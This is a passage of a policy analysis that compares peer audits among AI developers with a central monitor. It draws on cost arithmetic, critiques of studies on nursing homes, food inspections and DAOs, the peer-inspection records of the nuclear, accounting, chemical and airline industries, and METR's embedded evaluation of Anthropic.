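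AI developers who test one another also repeat work. If each of n developers audits all the others, they do n(n − 1) audits in total. A central body could audit each developer once and share the results, which takes only n audits, but the body must first be set up. Suppose setting it up costs as much as 24 audits, and an audit costs the same whoever does it.

| Firms | Every firm audits every other | Three peers audit each firm | One peer audits each firm | Central body, including set-up |
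|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 56 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 12 | 132 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 20 | 380 | 60 | 20 | 44 |

The central body breaks even at six firms if every firm audits every other, and at 12 if three peers audit each firm. If only one peer audits each firm, the body never breaks even, because no audits are duplicated. In general, if k peers audit each firm and setting up the body costs as much as F audits, it breaks even at F/(k − 1) firms.

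Developers could therefore move the threshold by changing how many peers audit each firm. Assigning a single tester to each developer would always be cheapest, but in Carpenter's experiment a single watcher made no difference. If half of the other developers audited each one, the central body would be cheaper once there were nine or more firms.

The set-up cost of 24 audits is invented, and the threshold is sensitive to it. If set-up cost as much as 100 audits, the central body would become cheaper at 12 firms when every firm audits every other, and would break even at 50 when three peers audit each firm. But the table charges the whole set-up cost to one round of audits. If the body lasted for five annual rounds, the set-up cost would be about five audits a year, and the body would be cheaper than either peer arrangement with only four firms.

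Each audit may also cost a central body more than it would cost a rival, since rivals build similar models and know where to look. If the central body's audits cost 50% more, the thresholds of six and 12 firms would rise to seven and 16. If they cost three times as much, having three peers audit each firm would be cheaper for any number of firms.

The audited firm also has expenses, because it has to vet the testers, provide secure access and answer their questions. In a group of 12, it might do this for 11 rivals or for one central body. If hosting an audit cost half as much as carrying it out, the number of firms at which the central body and the three-peer arrangement cost the same would fall from 12 to eight.

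These figures all assume that peers carry out every audit they have promised. If some free-ride, peer monitoring will look cheaper than in the table, but only because peers are doing fewer audits.

### When a second audit is worth having

The cheaper arrangement is not better if it misses more faults. Suppose each audit independently has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious fault. If three peers each audit a firm once, at least one of them will find the fault 94 percent of the time, while a central body that audits once will find it 60 percent of the time. To match the peers, the central body would have to audit every firm three times. It would then do as many audits as they do and still have to pay its set-up cost, so it would not be cheaper at any number of firms.

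If developers showed a central body training records that they hid from rivals, its chance of finding the fault in one audit might rise to 80 percent. Two audits would then find the fault 96 percent of the time, and the break-even point between the central body and three peers would be 24 firms. If one central audit were as good as three peer audits, the threshold would return to 12.

In practice, repeated audits are unlikely to be so independent. Firms that use the same published tests will tend to miss the same faults, so the third peer's audit may add little. A central body's second audit may add even less if the same people run the same tests.

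The reason peers repeat one another's work therefore matters. If Cedar retests Alder's model only because it doesn't trust Birch's report, a body that both trusted could save the expense of the retest without losing anything. But if Cedar's staff would look for dangers that Birch's had not thought of, replacing both with a single central audit would lose that extra search. Diamond's savers are in the first case, since a second look at the same accounts tells them nothing new.

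Savers also have to trust the bank. In Diamond's model, the bank promises its depositors a fixed payment and suffers a penalty if it can't pay, which gives it a reason to check its borrowers properly. But even a careful bank sometimes has bad luck. A bank with one loan that has a 10 percent chance of failing will be unable to pay 10 percent of the time. If it has a hundred such loans, unrelated to one another, and enough money in reserve to survive 20 failures, it will be unable to pay less than once in a thousand times. The expected penalty per loan therefore shrinks as the bank grows, which gives delegated monitoring a second advantage in large groups.

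The second advantage may not carry over well to AI. A body that audited 12 developers would have a longer record than one that audited three, which would make it easier to tell carelessness from bad luck. But very serious accidents are rare, so even a long record might contain few of them. Developers also use similar methods, so a single overlooked weakness could affect many of their models at once, much as a recession can ruin many of a bank's borrowers.

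### Looking for a threshold in nursing homes

*Too Big to Monitor?* also tests its theory on American nursing homes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, oversees them and rates each from one to five stars. It designates some of the worst as Special Focus Facilities, which it supervises more closely.

Tchuente groups the homes by county and by the chain that owns them, and counts the Special Focus Facilities in each group. Tchuente then fits a line relating this count to the logarithm of the group's size. The line may bend once, at the point that gives the best fit. The reported bend is near seven homes for counties and 34 for chains. For counties, the slope is 0.12 before the bend and 1.46 after it.

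According to the theory, homes in large groups should also resemble their peers more closely and vary more in quality. Tchuente measures the resemblance by how much higher a home's score tends to be when its peers' average score is one point higher. The table shows the results on either side of the bend. Deficiencies are the faults that inspectors record.

| Measure | Small counties | Large counties | Small chains | Large chains |
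|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to peers, overall rating | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Resemblance to peers, staffing rating | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Resemblance to peers, deficiencies | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Variance of overall ratings | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Variance of staffing ratings | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| Variance of deficiencies | 92 | 178 | 157 | 135 |

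Homes in large counties resemble their neighbours much more on all three measures, but homes in large chains show a clear increase in resemblance only on the overall rating. Across six comparisons, variance is higher in large groups in one, for deficiencies in counties, and lower in four. Tchuente acknowledges that the prediction fails for chains and suggests that big companies standardise their homes.

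In the model, variance rises with λ when the network's size is fixed, but a larger network doesn't by itself increase variance. If λ stays at 0.45 and the network grows from two facilities to 20, the variance of a facility's effort falls from 1.9 to 1.1 times that of the random shocks it receives, because the other facilities' shocks increasingly cancel each other out.

Tchuente reports that deficiencies per home rose by about 0.6 more between inspections in large counties than in smaller ones, while the difference for large chains could be due to chance. The direction of the county result is uncertain because the calculation subtracts deficiencies in cycle 1 from those in a cycle labelled 23. CMS normally labels the most recent cycle as 1, and if Tchuente does the same, a higher figure means that a home improved.

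A more basic limitation is that every home is under the same system, in which CMS sets the rules and state agencies inspect the homes in small and large counties alike. A real break at seven homes might mean that this system struggles in larger counties, but we couldn't tell from it whether a different system would do better.

### Would the same pattern appear without any threshold?

The bend in the county line could appear even if nothing changes at seven homes. Suppose one home in a hundred becomes a Special Focus Facility, whatever the size of its county. Counties with 5, 10, 20 and 40 homes will then average 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 such facilities. Each county size is double the one before, so the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the count rises by 0.05, then 0.1, then 0.2. On that scale the count follows a curve that keeps getting steeper, and fitting a line with one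 bend will put the bend somewhere along it.

Tchuente ran several checks for false breaks, but they could not have caught this one. One check looked for a break in the share of a county's homes that are non-profit and found only small, unstable ones, but a share doesn't automatically grow with the size of the county as a count does. The number of non-profit homes would have been a better check, and it would probably have bent upwards too. Dividing the number of Special Focus Facilities by the number of homes would have avoided the problem.

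The count is also partly a quota. The programme has 88 places because that is how many its funding covers (CMS, 2026). Each state has a fixed number of places, and CMS lists five candidates for each place, with a minimum of five and a maximum of 30 candidates per state. The same limits on candidates were already in place when Tchuente collected the data (CMS, 2023). The candidates are the homes with the most inspection points in their own state (CMS, 2023). If every home in the country got worse by the same amount, the number in the programme would stay the same.

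These rules allow a rough check on the slopes. Tchuente's paper describes the count as one of Special Focus Facilities, but its data also include the list of candidates. If the count includes both, it covers a little over 500 homes, or about 3.5 percent of the roughly 15,000 in the country. If that percentage were the same in every county, the curve would have a slope of 0.12 for a county with about three homes and 1.46 for one with about 42. Both are plausible sizes for counties on either side of the bend, so the reported slopes could occur even if large counties don't have a higher rate of failure.

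The stronger resemblance between neighbours in large counties has a similar explanation. In a county with three homes, a home has only two neighbours, so their average rating depends heavily on each one's peculiarities. In a county with 41 homes, the peculiarities of the 40 neighbours mostly cancel out, so their average is a good guide to local conditions that affect every home, such as the supply of nurses.

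Suppose that ratings have a variance of 2, close to the figure in the table, and that local conditions account for 0.15 of it and each home's own peculiarities for the other 1.85. If a home has m neighbours, its measured resemblance to them will be 0.15/(0.15 + 1.85/m). This is 0.14 with two neighbours and 0.76 with 40, almost exactly the difference Tchuente found, even though no home in this example influences another. Tchuente says that the figures are correlations rather than proof of influence, but still treats their rise as a sign that monitoring is under strain.

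The location of the county break is also unclear. The paper reports it as 2.20 on the logarithmic scale and converts this to about seven homes, but 2.20 corresponds to nine. A graph in the paper puts the break at 1.95, which does correspond to seven, and a table heading gives 9.5. The county regressions also have 3,853 observations, although the United States has only about 3,100 counties, so some counties may appear more than once.

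Large counties may still have special difficulty. But for these reasons, readers should not treat seven or 34 as the size at which monitoring fails, and they have even less reason to apply either number to AI developers.

### Food inspections, where the measure is better

In the follow-up on food safety, Tchuente uses a rate instead of a count. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects food businesses, partly through state agencies that work for it under contract. Tchuente studies about 142,000 inspections between 2009 and 2019 and calculates the share in each county that led to the most serious finding. The average was 4 percent.

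The best-fitting break is at 71 food businesses in a county. Above that number, each doubling in the number of businesses adds about 0.7 percentage points more to the rate of serious findings than a doubling below it does. Inspections per business also seem to grow more slowly in large counties, though this result is weak and could be due to chance. The same method finds no break in poverty, income or unemployment.

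This is better evidence that something changes with size, but it is fragile. When Tchuente uses the number of businesses instead of its logarithm, the break moves from 71 to 111 businesses and the change in slope disappears, leaving only a jump of about 0.9 points. Searching over a coarser set of possible breaks moves it to 95. The breaks also differ between industries, such as 14 businesses for grocery wholesalers and 18 for bakeries. Tchuente concludes that no single cutoff applies everywhere.

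The FDA chooses whom to inspect partly by risk, as Tchuente notes, so a higher rate of serious findings could mean either that businesses are worse or that inspectors are choosing better targets. More importantly for the choice between peers and a central monitor, the inspectors answer to a national regulator. Tchuente calls the system decentralised because local offices and state agencies do the work, but no food business inspects its competitors. If inspections do become less effective in crowded counties, that finding applies to a system much closer to a central monitor than to a group of peers.

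### Voluntary monitoring in online organisations

The other follow-up is closer to peer monitoring, because nobody has to take part. Tchuente studies data from 2020 to 2022 on 136 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote on proposals using digital tokens. Members are supposed to read and judge each proposal, a form of monitoring that benefits the whole group.

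More proposals bring out more voters, but the effect weakens as proposals increase. Below about nine proposals a quarter, a 10 percent increase in proposals goes with an 11 percent increase in voters. Above nine, it goes with an increase of only about 6 percent, so each voter has more to read. The threshold is uncertain, because when Tchuente repeats the calculation on random samples of the DAOs, it mostly falls between two and 34 proposals a quarter.

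Voting power also becomes more concentrated in busy quarters. As the number of proposals grows, votes spread across more members up to roughly 17 proposals a quarter, then become concentrated among fewer. This turning point is even less certain than the first, and Tchuente warns against reading much into its exact position. Even in the median quarter, the three largest voters cast 89 percent of the votes.

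These results are correlations too. A bitter dispute, for instance, could both produce many proposals and bring out particular voters. Casting a vote takes far less work than testing an AI model, and doesn't show that the voter read the proposal. The breaks also concern the amount of work, and Tchuente doesn't test what happens when a DAO gains members.

For AI developers, though, the amount of work may be a more useful measure than the number of firms. Five firms that each release a model every month have more to test than ten that each release two a year. If testing followed the pattern in the DAOs, it would continue as the work increased, but a few of the best-staffed firms would do a growing share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI might end up testing most of a 12-firm group's models. That would avoid some of the repeated work, as a central body would, but the group would depend on two competitors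 for most of its checking.

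## What happened in industries where competitors inspected one another?

Competitors have inspected one another for decades in nuclear power and accounting. They found real faults, and after a bad report a firm could lose clients or its executives could lose their jobs. Some American chemical companies made promises without inspections, and they cleaned up more slowly than the industry as a whole. Airlines share audits, which saves their partners from repeating them. These industries offer good evidence on what makes inspections effective but very little on how inspection changes as more firms join, and none of the evidence concerns AI.

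### Nuclear power

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed account of what followed, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, so the industry's solidarity came from the crisis.

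After BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection went like this:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data that the plant has sent. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other plants for that one inspection. None of this last group may work for the utility under inspection.
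2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It examines operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watches the operators handle exercises in a simulator.
3. The inspectors take a week to write their report, and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president.
4. The plant replies in writing with what it will do about each problem. INPO follows the weakest plants more closely and arranges help from others.
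5. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade.

About 40 percent of sites got a rating of 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the rating to the other chief executives on the spot. A rating of 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

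INPO is a central monitor that inspects every operator, but about two-thirds of each inspection team came from the operators themselves. The utilities adopted this arrangement without first trying to inspect one another in pairs, so their experience doesn't show whether inspection in pairs would have failed. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor.

A poor grade also cost the utility money. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost production through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and sites with top grades pay lower premiums. The insurer's staff may read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight and would risk losing its insurance.

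INPO has a federal agency behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO keeps its grades from the public but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. At Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job, years of peer criticism through INPO did not fix the safety problems until the NRC closed the plant. INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive problems there in December 1984. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it, and its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

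Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the nuclear industry's safety gains to private but highly critical reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. The chairman of one power company said he always knew how its two reactors were doing but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The explanation is probably partly right, since the NRC could already close plants before INPO existed, and the Three Mile Island accident still happened. But executives who attended the review meetings after 1988 also knew what had happened at Peach Bottom, so fear of similar consequences may have influenced them too.

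It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. The oil-spill commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it calls collective radiation accident rates. But INPO inspected every American site, which leaves no uninspected group for comparison, and much else changed after Three Mile Island. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the NRC and the utilities' safety culture as well as INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants with too little rigour, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

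After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators in many countries formed a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It works through regional centres, like the local monitors that Dixit proposed for traders. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, interviewed an INPO executive about this work. WANO's Atlanta centre covers plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China. American staff visit one Chinese plant, at Shidao Bay, several times a year. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine, and a new centre is being set up in Shanghai.

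Political rivalry therefore doesn't rule out inspection across borders, even between the United States and China. But an American utility doesn't lose customers when a Chinese reactor runs well, and it has a strong interest in preventing a meltdown there.

### Accounting

American accounting firms that audit public companies reviewed one another from the late 1970s until 2004. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up the programme after a series of scandals. Each firm in the programme had a review every three years. It chose its own reviewer, but the institute banned two firms from reviewing each other.

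Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 of these reviews, nearly all from 2000 to 2003. The reviewer was another firm in 914 cases, an association of accounting firms in 73, and a team picked by the institute in 14. No two firms reviewed each other, so the ban on doing so seems to have worked.

Reviewers interviewed a firm's staff and read a sample of its working papers, but they did not directly test whether its audits had reached the right conclusions. The firm could prepare for a review by tidying its files and coaching its staff. Critics in Congress and elsewhere dismissed the programme as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

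Hilary and Lennox tested this by looking at what clients did. The institute published every opinion, so if the opinions were worthless, companies choosing an auditor should have ignored them. The table shows what happened over the following year.

| Reviewer's opinion | Firms | Average change in public-company clients | Firms that lost more clients than they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% | 6% |
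| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 29% |

Two findings suggest that clients were responding to the opinions and not already leaving bad firms. The opinions were unrelated to firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before, and clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves rather than to visible ones. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, had cited for misleading accounts. This result is weaker because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide where to investigate.

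The reviewers found problems and reported at least some of them, but the penalty was mild. Most of the firms reported to have serious weaknesses saw no net change in clients. Reviewers reported such weaknesses at only 4 percent of firms, which may mean that they missed or excused many problems.

Competitors gave less favourable opinions than other reviewers did. Hilary and Lennox counted two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if they were close to each other, and the difference in opinions was about twice as large when "close" meant within 50 miles as when it meant within 150. Each reviewed firm had to write to the institute afterwards and could object, but Hilary and Lennox found no letter in which a firm disagreed with its review. They therefore suspect that the other reviewers were too lenient rather than that competitors were unfair.

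The 14 teams that the institute picked were also stricter than the other reviewers. This is the closest any of these industries comes to a direct comparison between reviewers chosen centrally and those chosen by the firm, but 14 reviews are too few to rely on.

Firms also used their freedom to choose their reviewers. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, looked at 907 pairs of consecutive reviews. After a review that found serious weaknesses, 18 of 26 firms changed reviewer, compared with 283 of 881, or about a third, after a more favorable review. The statistical evidence that changing got them a better opinion is weak, but they evidently hoped it would.

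The programme lost its authority in a few months. In December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave a clean opinion to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, an energy company that had just collapsed. Soon afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the programme, voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself and did so on 1 May, according to its annual report (2002). That summer, after a scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) with its own inspectors. Checking moved to a central body because the public had stopped believing the reviews, not because anyone argued that there were too many firms.

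### What clients lost when a public inspector took over

The new inspectors don't work for accounting firms, and the firms can't choose them. Clients nevertheless learned less from the inspectors' reports than from the earlier peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman studied the first 545 inspection reports and found that firms with many reported faults did not lose clients at a significantly higher rate.

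The way the PCAOB reports its findings seems to explain this. By law, it must keep a firm's quality-control weaknesses out of the public report if the firm fixes them within a year. Such weaknesses had made up a third of those listed in the peer reviews. The PCAOB also lists individual faults without giving an overall verdict, and it looks at more audits at larger firms, so the best-known firms tend to have the longest lists. Lennox and Pittman show that the old reviews had influenced clients mainly through the quality-control weaknesses and the overall verdict, which the new reports left out.

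An earlier version of the same research concluded that the public inspections had improved audits, even though clients couldn't tell from the reports, according to CFO magazine at the time. Lennox and Pittman also cite a study by Katherine Gunny and Tracey Zhang in which the inspectors' findings were a better guide to the quality of clients' earnings than the peer reviews were. The public inspector may therefore have been better than peers at finding faults and getting firms to fix them, but worse at informing clients.

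The institute kept peer review for audits of private companies, and the PCAOB relied on old peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, those reviews had found serious weaknesses in 12 percent. The figure was 3 percent for firms inspected in 2005 and zero for those inspected later.

Many firms treated central monitoring as a substitute for peer review. The number of new peer reviews fell from 316 in 2004 to 249 in 2006 and 11 in 2007, and firms that had received bad opinions were the most likely to drop out. If a government agency began inspecting AI developers, they might also drop any voluntary testing of one another, starting with the developers that had done worst in it.

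### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls found that only people living near a plant distinguished between companies.

The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how it worked. About 180 firms belonged to the association, and all had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each firm to have a programme for cutting pollution, for instance, but not to cut it by any given amount. No one inspected the firms. Each assessed its own progress once a year,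 and its chief executive signed the result.

A bad result brought almost no penalty. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for falling short. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrast the association with INPO, which by then had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. They add that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another.

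There was still reason to think it might work, because the association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could share good methods and embarrass laggards. But a firm with a poor record could also join to improve its image and then do little, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell which firms were good.

The second account fits the pollution data better. Lenox told a student newspaper that members improved more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The trade association replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used records from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to separate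 the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that joined and those that didn't. They found that members' plants polluted more.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* suggests that members had fewer accidents. One possible explanation is that companies bear much of the loss from their own accidents, while pollution mostly harms other people. Accidents in the American chemical industry cause losses of $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A code without inspections may be enough to help firms do what is already in their financial interest, but not to make them do more.

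From 2005 the association required members to have an outside auditor certify them. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions from members' plants did not start to fall faster relative to those from other plants, and stayed higher throughout. They present these findings as qualifications to a more favourable result, so certification may have done some good. But the auditors were certifying that a firm had a management system, not measuring its emissions.

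The American Chemistry Council still relies on outside auditors. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits. It also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but does not compare this with other firms' results.

### Airlines

Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, so a passenger who books with one may fly on another's plane. Each airline therefore has a reason to check its partners' safety, and one with many partners may face many audits that check mostly the same things.

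In 2003 the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), launched a shared audit programme. Outside organisations audit each airline against a single standard, and other airlines can read the report instead of sending their own team. IATA later made passing the audit a condition of membership. The programme replaces fewer audits if some of an airline's partners would never have audited it, or if they still insist on doing their own.

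The airline industry is the only one of the four that switched to a shared scheme to avoid duplicated audits, but its experience doesn't show how many airlines there had to be before the switch was worthwhile.

Most of the improvement in air safety came before the shared audit and so cannot be credited to it. The oil-spill commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although there were at least ten times as many flights by then. It describes how the planemaker Boeing worked closely with the Federal Aviation Administration, the government regulator. Boeing had its own reason to help, since only a fifth of Americans in the 1950s were willing to fly.

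### What gave the inspections force

| | Nuclear power | Accounting | Chemicals | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | 26 utilities | About 1,000 firms | About 180 firms | Several hundred airlines |
| Who checked | Teams drawn largely from other plants | Usually one other firm | The firm itself; later an outside auditor | Partners; later a shared outside auditor |
| Cost of a bad report | Embarrassment, higher premiums, sometimes executives' jobs | Some lost clients | Very little | Possible loss of partners or membership |
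| Outside backstop | A regulator that could close the plant | The SEC | Pollution and safety laws, but nobody to enforce the code | National aviation regulators |
| Move to a central body | At the start, after an accident | 2004, after scandals | None, though outside auditors came in | 2003, to save repeated work |

The chemical companies did worst, though their group was neither the largest nor the smallest. It differed from the others in that nobody checked compliance and nothing happened to a firm that fell short. King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

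Chemical firms adopted a common safety code because a failure at one could hurt them all, but that did not make them carry it out. Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that trade associations impose them in industries that the public distrusts as a whole. That describes both chemicals and nuclear power, but only the nuclear industry went on to inspect its members. Accounting firms depended less on one another's reputations. When clients left a firm that had received a bad opinion from its reviewers, other firms took them on.

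The industries also differed in whether they published their findings. INPO could keep its grades secret because those who penalized poor performance (other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC) could all see the grades or hear about the worst cases. In accounting, the penalty came from clients, so it depended on publication, and it weakened when the PCAOB's reports gave clients less information. Developers who exchange findings privately, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, have no equivalent of INPO's insurer or regulator. Until they do, publishing test results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, is the more promising way to ensure that bad results have consequences.

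That exchange was also reciprocal, which the accountants' institute did not allow. If there are only two firms, they have to test each other, but three or more can test in a ring, as DeAngelo and Gee's students did, so that no firm tests its own tester. A slightly larger group is better than a pair in this respect, though a firm might still go easy on a rival that could influence the firm's own tester.

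### Which of these industries tests growth in numbers?

The studies compare firms with good and bad reviews, members with non-members, and one system with its successor. None directly tests whether peer inspection holds up as the number of firms grows, which would require comparing the same kind of inspection in a small group and a large one, or in one group before and after more firms joined.

Accounting is the most relevant case, because it shows that mutual review can last more than 20 years among around 1,000 firms. Peer monitoring therefore doesn't have to collapse beyond a dozen members. But the firms managed this by having one reviewer each, and those that audited public companies had to take part. Only 21 percent of the reviewed firms had reviewed another. A larger group also makes it easier to find a lenient reviewer, since a firm has two to choose from in a group of three and about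 a thousand in a group like this one. Assigning reviewers would have removed that advantage, and assignment would matter more for twelve AI developers than for three.

The number of nuclear operators has changed little by comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once counted 27 members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, compared with 26 utilities in 2011. The World Association of Nuclear Operators spread across the world by dividing its work among regional centres, but there are no published comparisons of how well its reviews worked before and after that expansion.

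A better test may be under way, because start-ups and established companies are developing many new kinds of reactor and INPO wants them to join. Its executive told Gallier that a fair number already belong to its programme for suppliers, but that it has had little communication with some of the others, many of which are designing very small reactors. If these companies build plants and INPO inspects them as it does the old ones, the results could show how an established system copes with newcomers that have less experience and different technology, but not how a purely voluntary system would cope.

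### Inspectors who want the same customers

An engineer who inspects another utility's nuclear plant is rarely a commercial threat to it. Most American plants sell power in their own regions. Some compete in wholesale markets, but buyers there don't choose electricity by how advanced the reactor is. A plant in Georgia loses nothing if an inspector from Illinois learns from it how to maintain pumps better.

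AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and their methods are a large part of what they sell. An inspection modeled on INPO's would send about a dozen people from rival companies into Alder for two weeks to read its records and watch its staff. They would learn more about Alder's safety than they could through an API, but they might also learn how to build its next model.

The oil-spill commission heard the same objection when it asked whether oil companies could copy INPO. The head of the federal offshore regulator warned that inspections might reveal technical secrets that companies would not want to share, although ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary." Oil executives would also need assurance that working together on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. The commission thought an institute could still work if its own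 staff led the inspections, with help from experts on loan, and if it protected confidential information.

Accounting firms compete for clients, and this rivalry made them stricter when they reviewed one another. This is encouraging for AI, but AI developers have far more valuable secrets to protect, such as their training methods. Accounting firms all apply the same published standards, and a reviewer who reads a competitor's checklists learns little that would help win business.

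The closest parallel to AI developers may be the companies designing new reactors, which compete for investors as well as customers. They want to protect their designs, so INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them so that they can talk. The utilities, by contrast, have shared their operating problems for more than 40 years and still remember the accident that led them to start. INPO's executive told Gallier that it is still trying to reach "the right level of sharing" with the newcomers.

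## Who could act as central monitor, and what can go wrong?

AI developers could create a central monitor themselves, all accept the same independent auditor, or answer to a government agency. No organisation checks every developer today. Independent evaluators have deep access at Anthropic and some access at OpenAI but can't penalise anyone, while governments can fine a developer or take its model off the market. A body run by the developers would probably be the most lenient of the three. The evidence on access and legal powers comes from the AI industry, but most of the evidence on how monitors fail, and on whether firms would create one, comes from economic models and laboratory games.

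| | Developers' own body | Independent auditor | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever members agree to show | Up to an employee's level, if the developer agrees | Whatever the law can compel |
| Independence | Weak, since members run it | Better, unless the developer pays or can end the contract | Free of the firms' money, but open to lobbying and politics |
| Who pays | Members | The developer, donors or a shared fund | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
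| Power to penalise | Expulsion, within the limits of antitrust law | Publishing a bad report or withholding approval | Fines, recalls and blocked releases |
| What exists for AI | The Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't inspect its members | Evaluators at individual developers | European and Californian law, and a voluntary American scheme |

The Forum could become a monitor like the nuclear operators' institute, but it would need inspectors and the right to send them into members' offices. It would also have to recruit the many developers that haven't joined.

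### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

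Review by METR avoids the main obstacle to inspection by a rival. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. METR can read that material and publish its conclusions without showing the material to OpenAI.

But the same secrets limit what METR can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to a note at the top, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions about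 risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

METR has shown some independence. In a separate review published the same day, it agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but publicly disagreed about whether they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

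In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence for the job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat such ties as conflicts of interest. The most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever powers it has given METR, and neither the terms announced in October nor the November reports resolve this.

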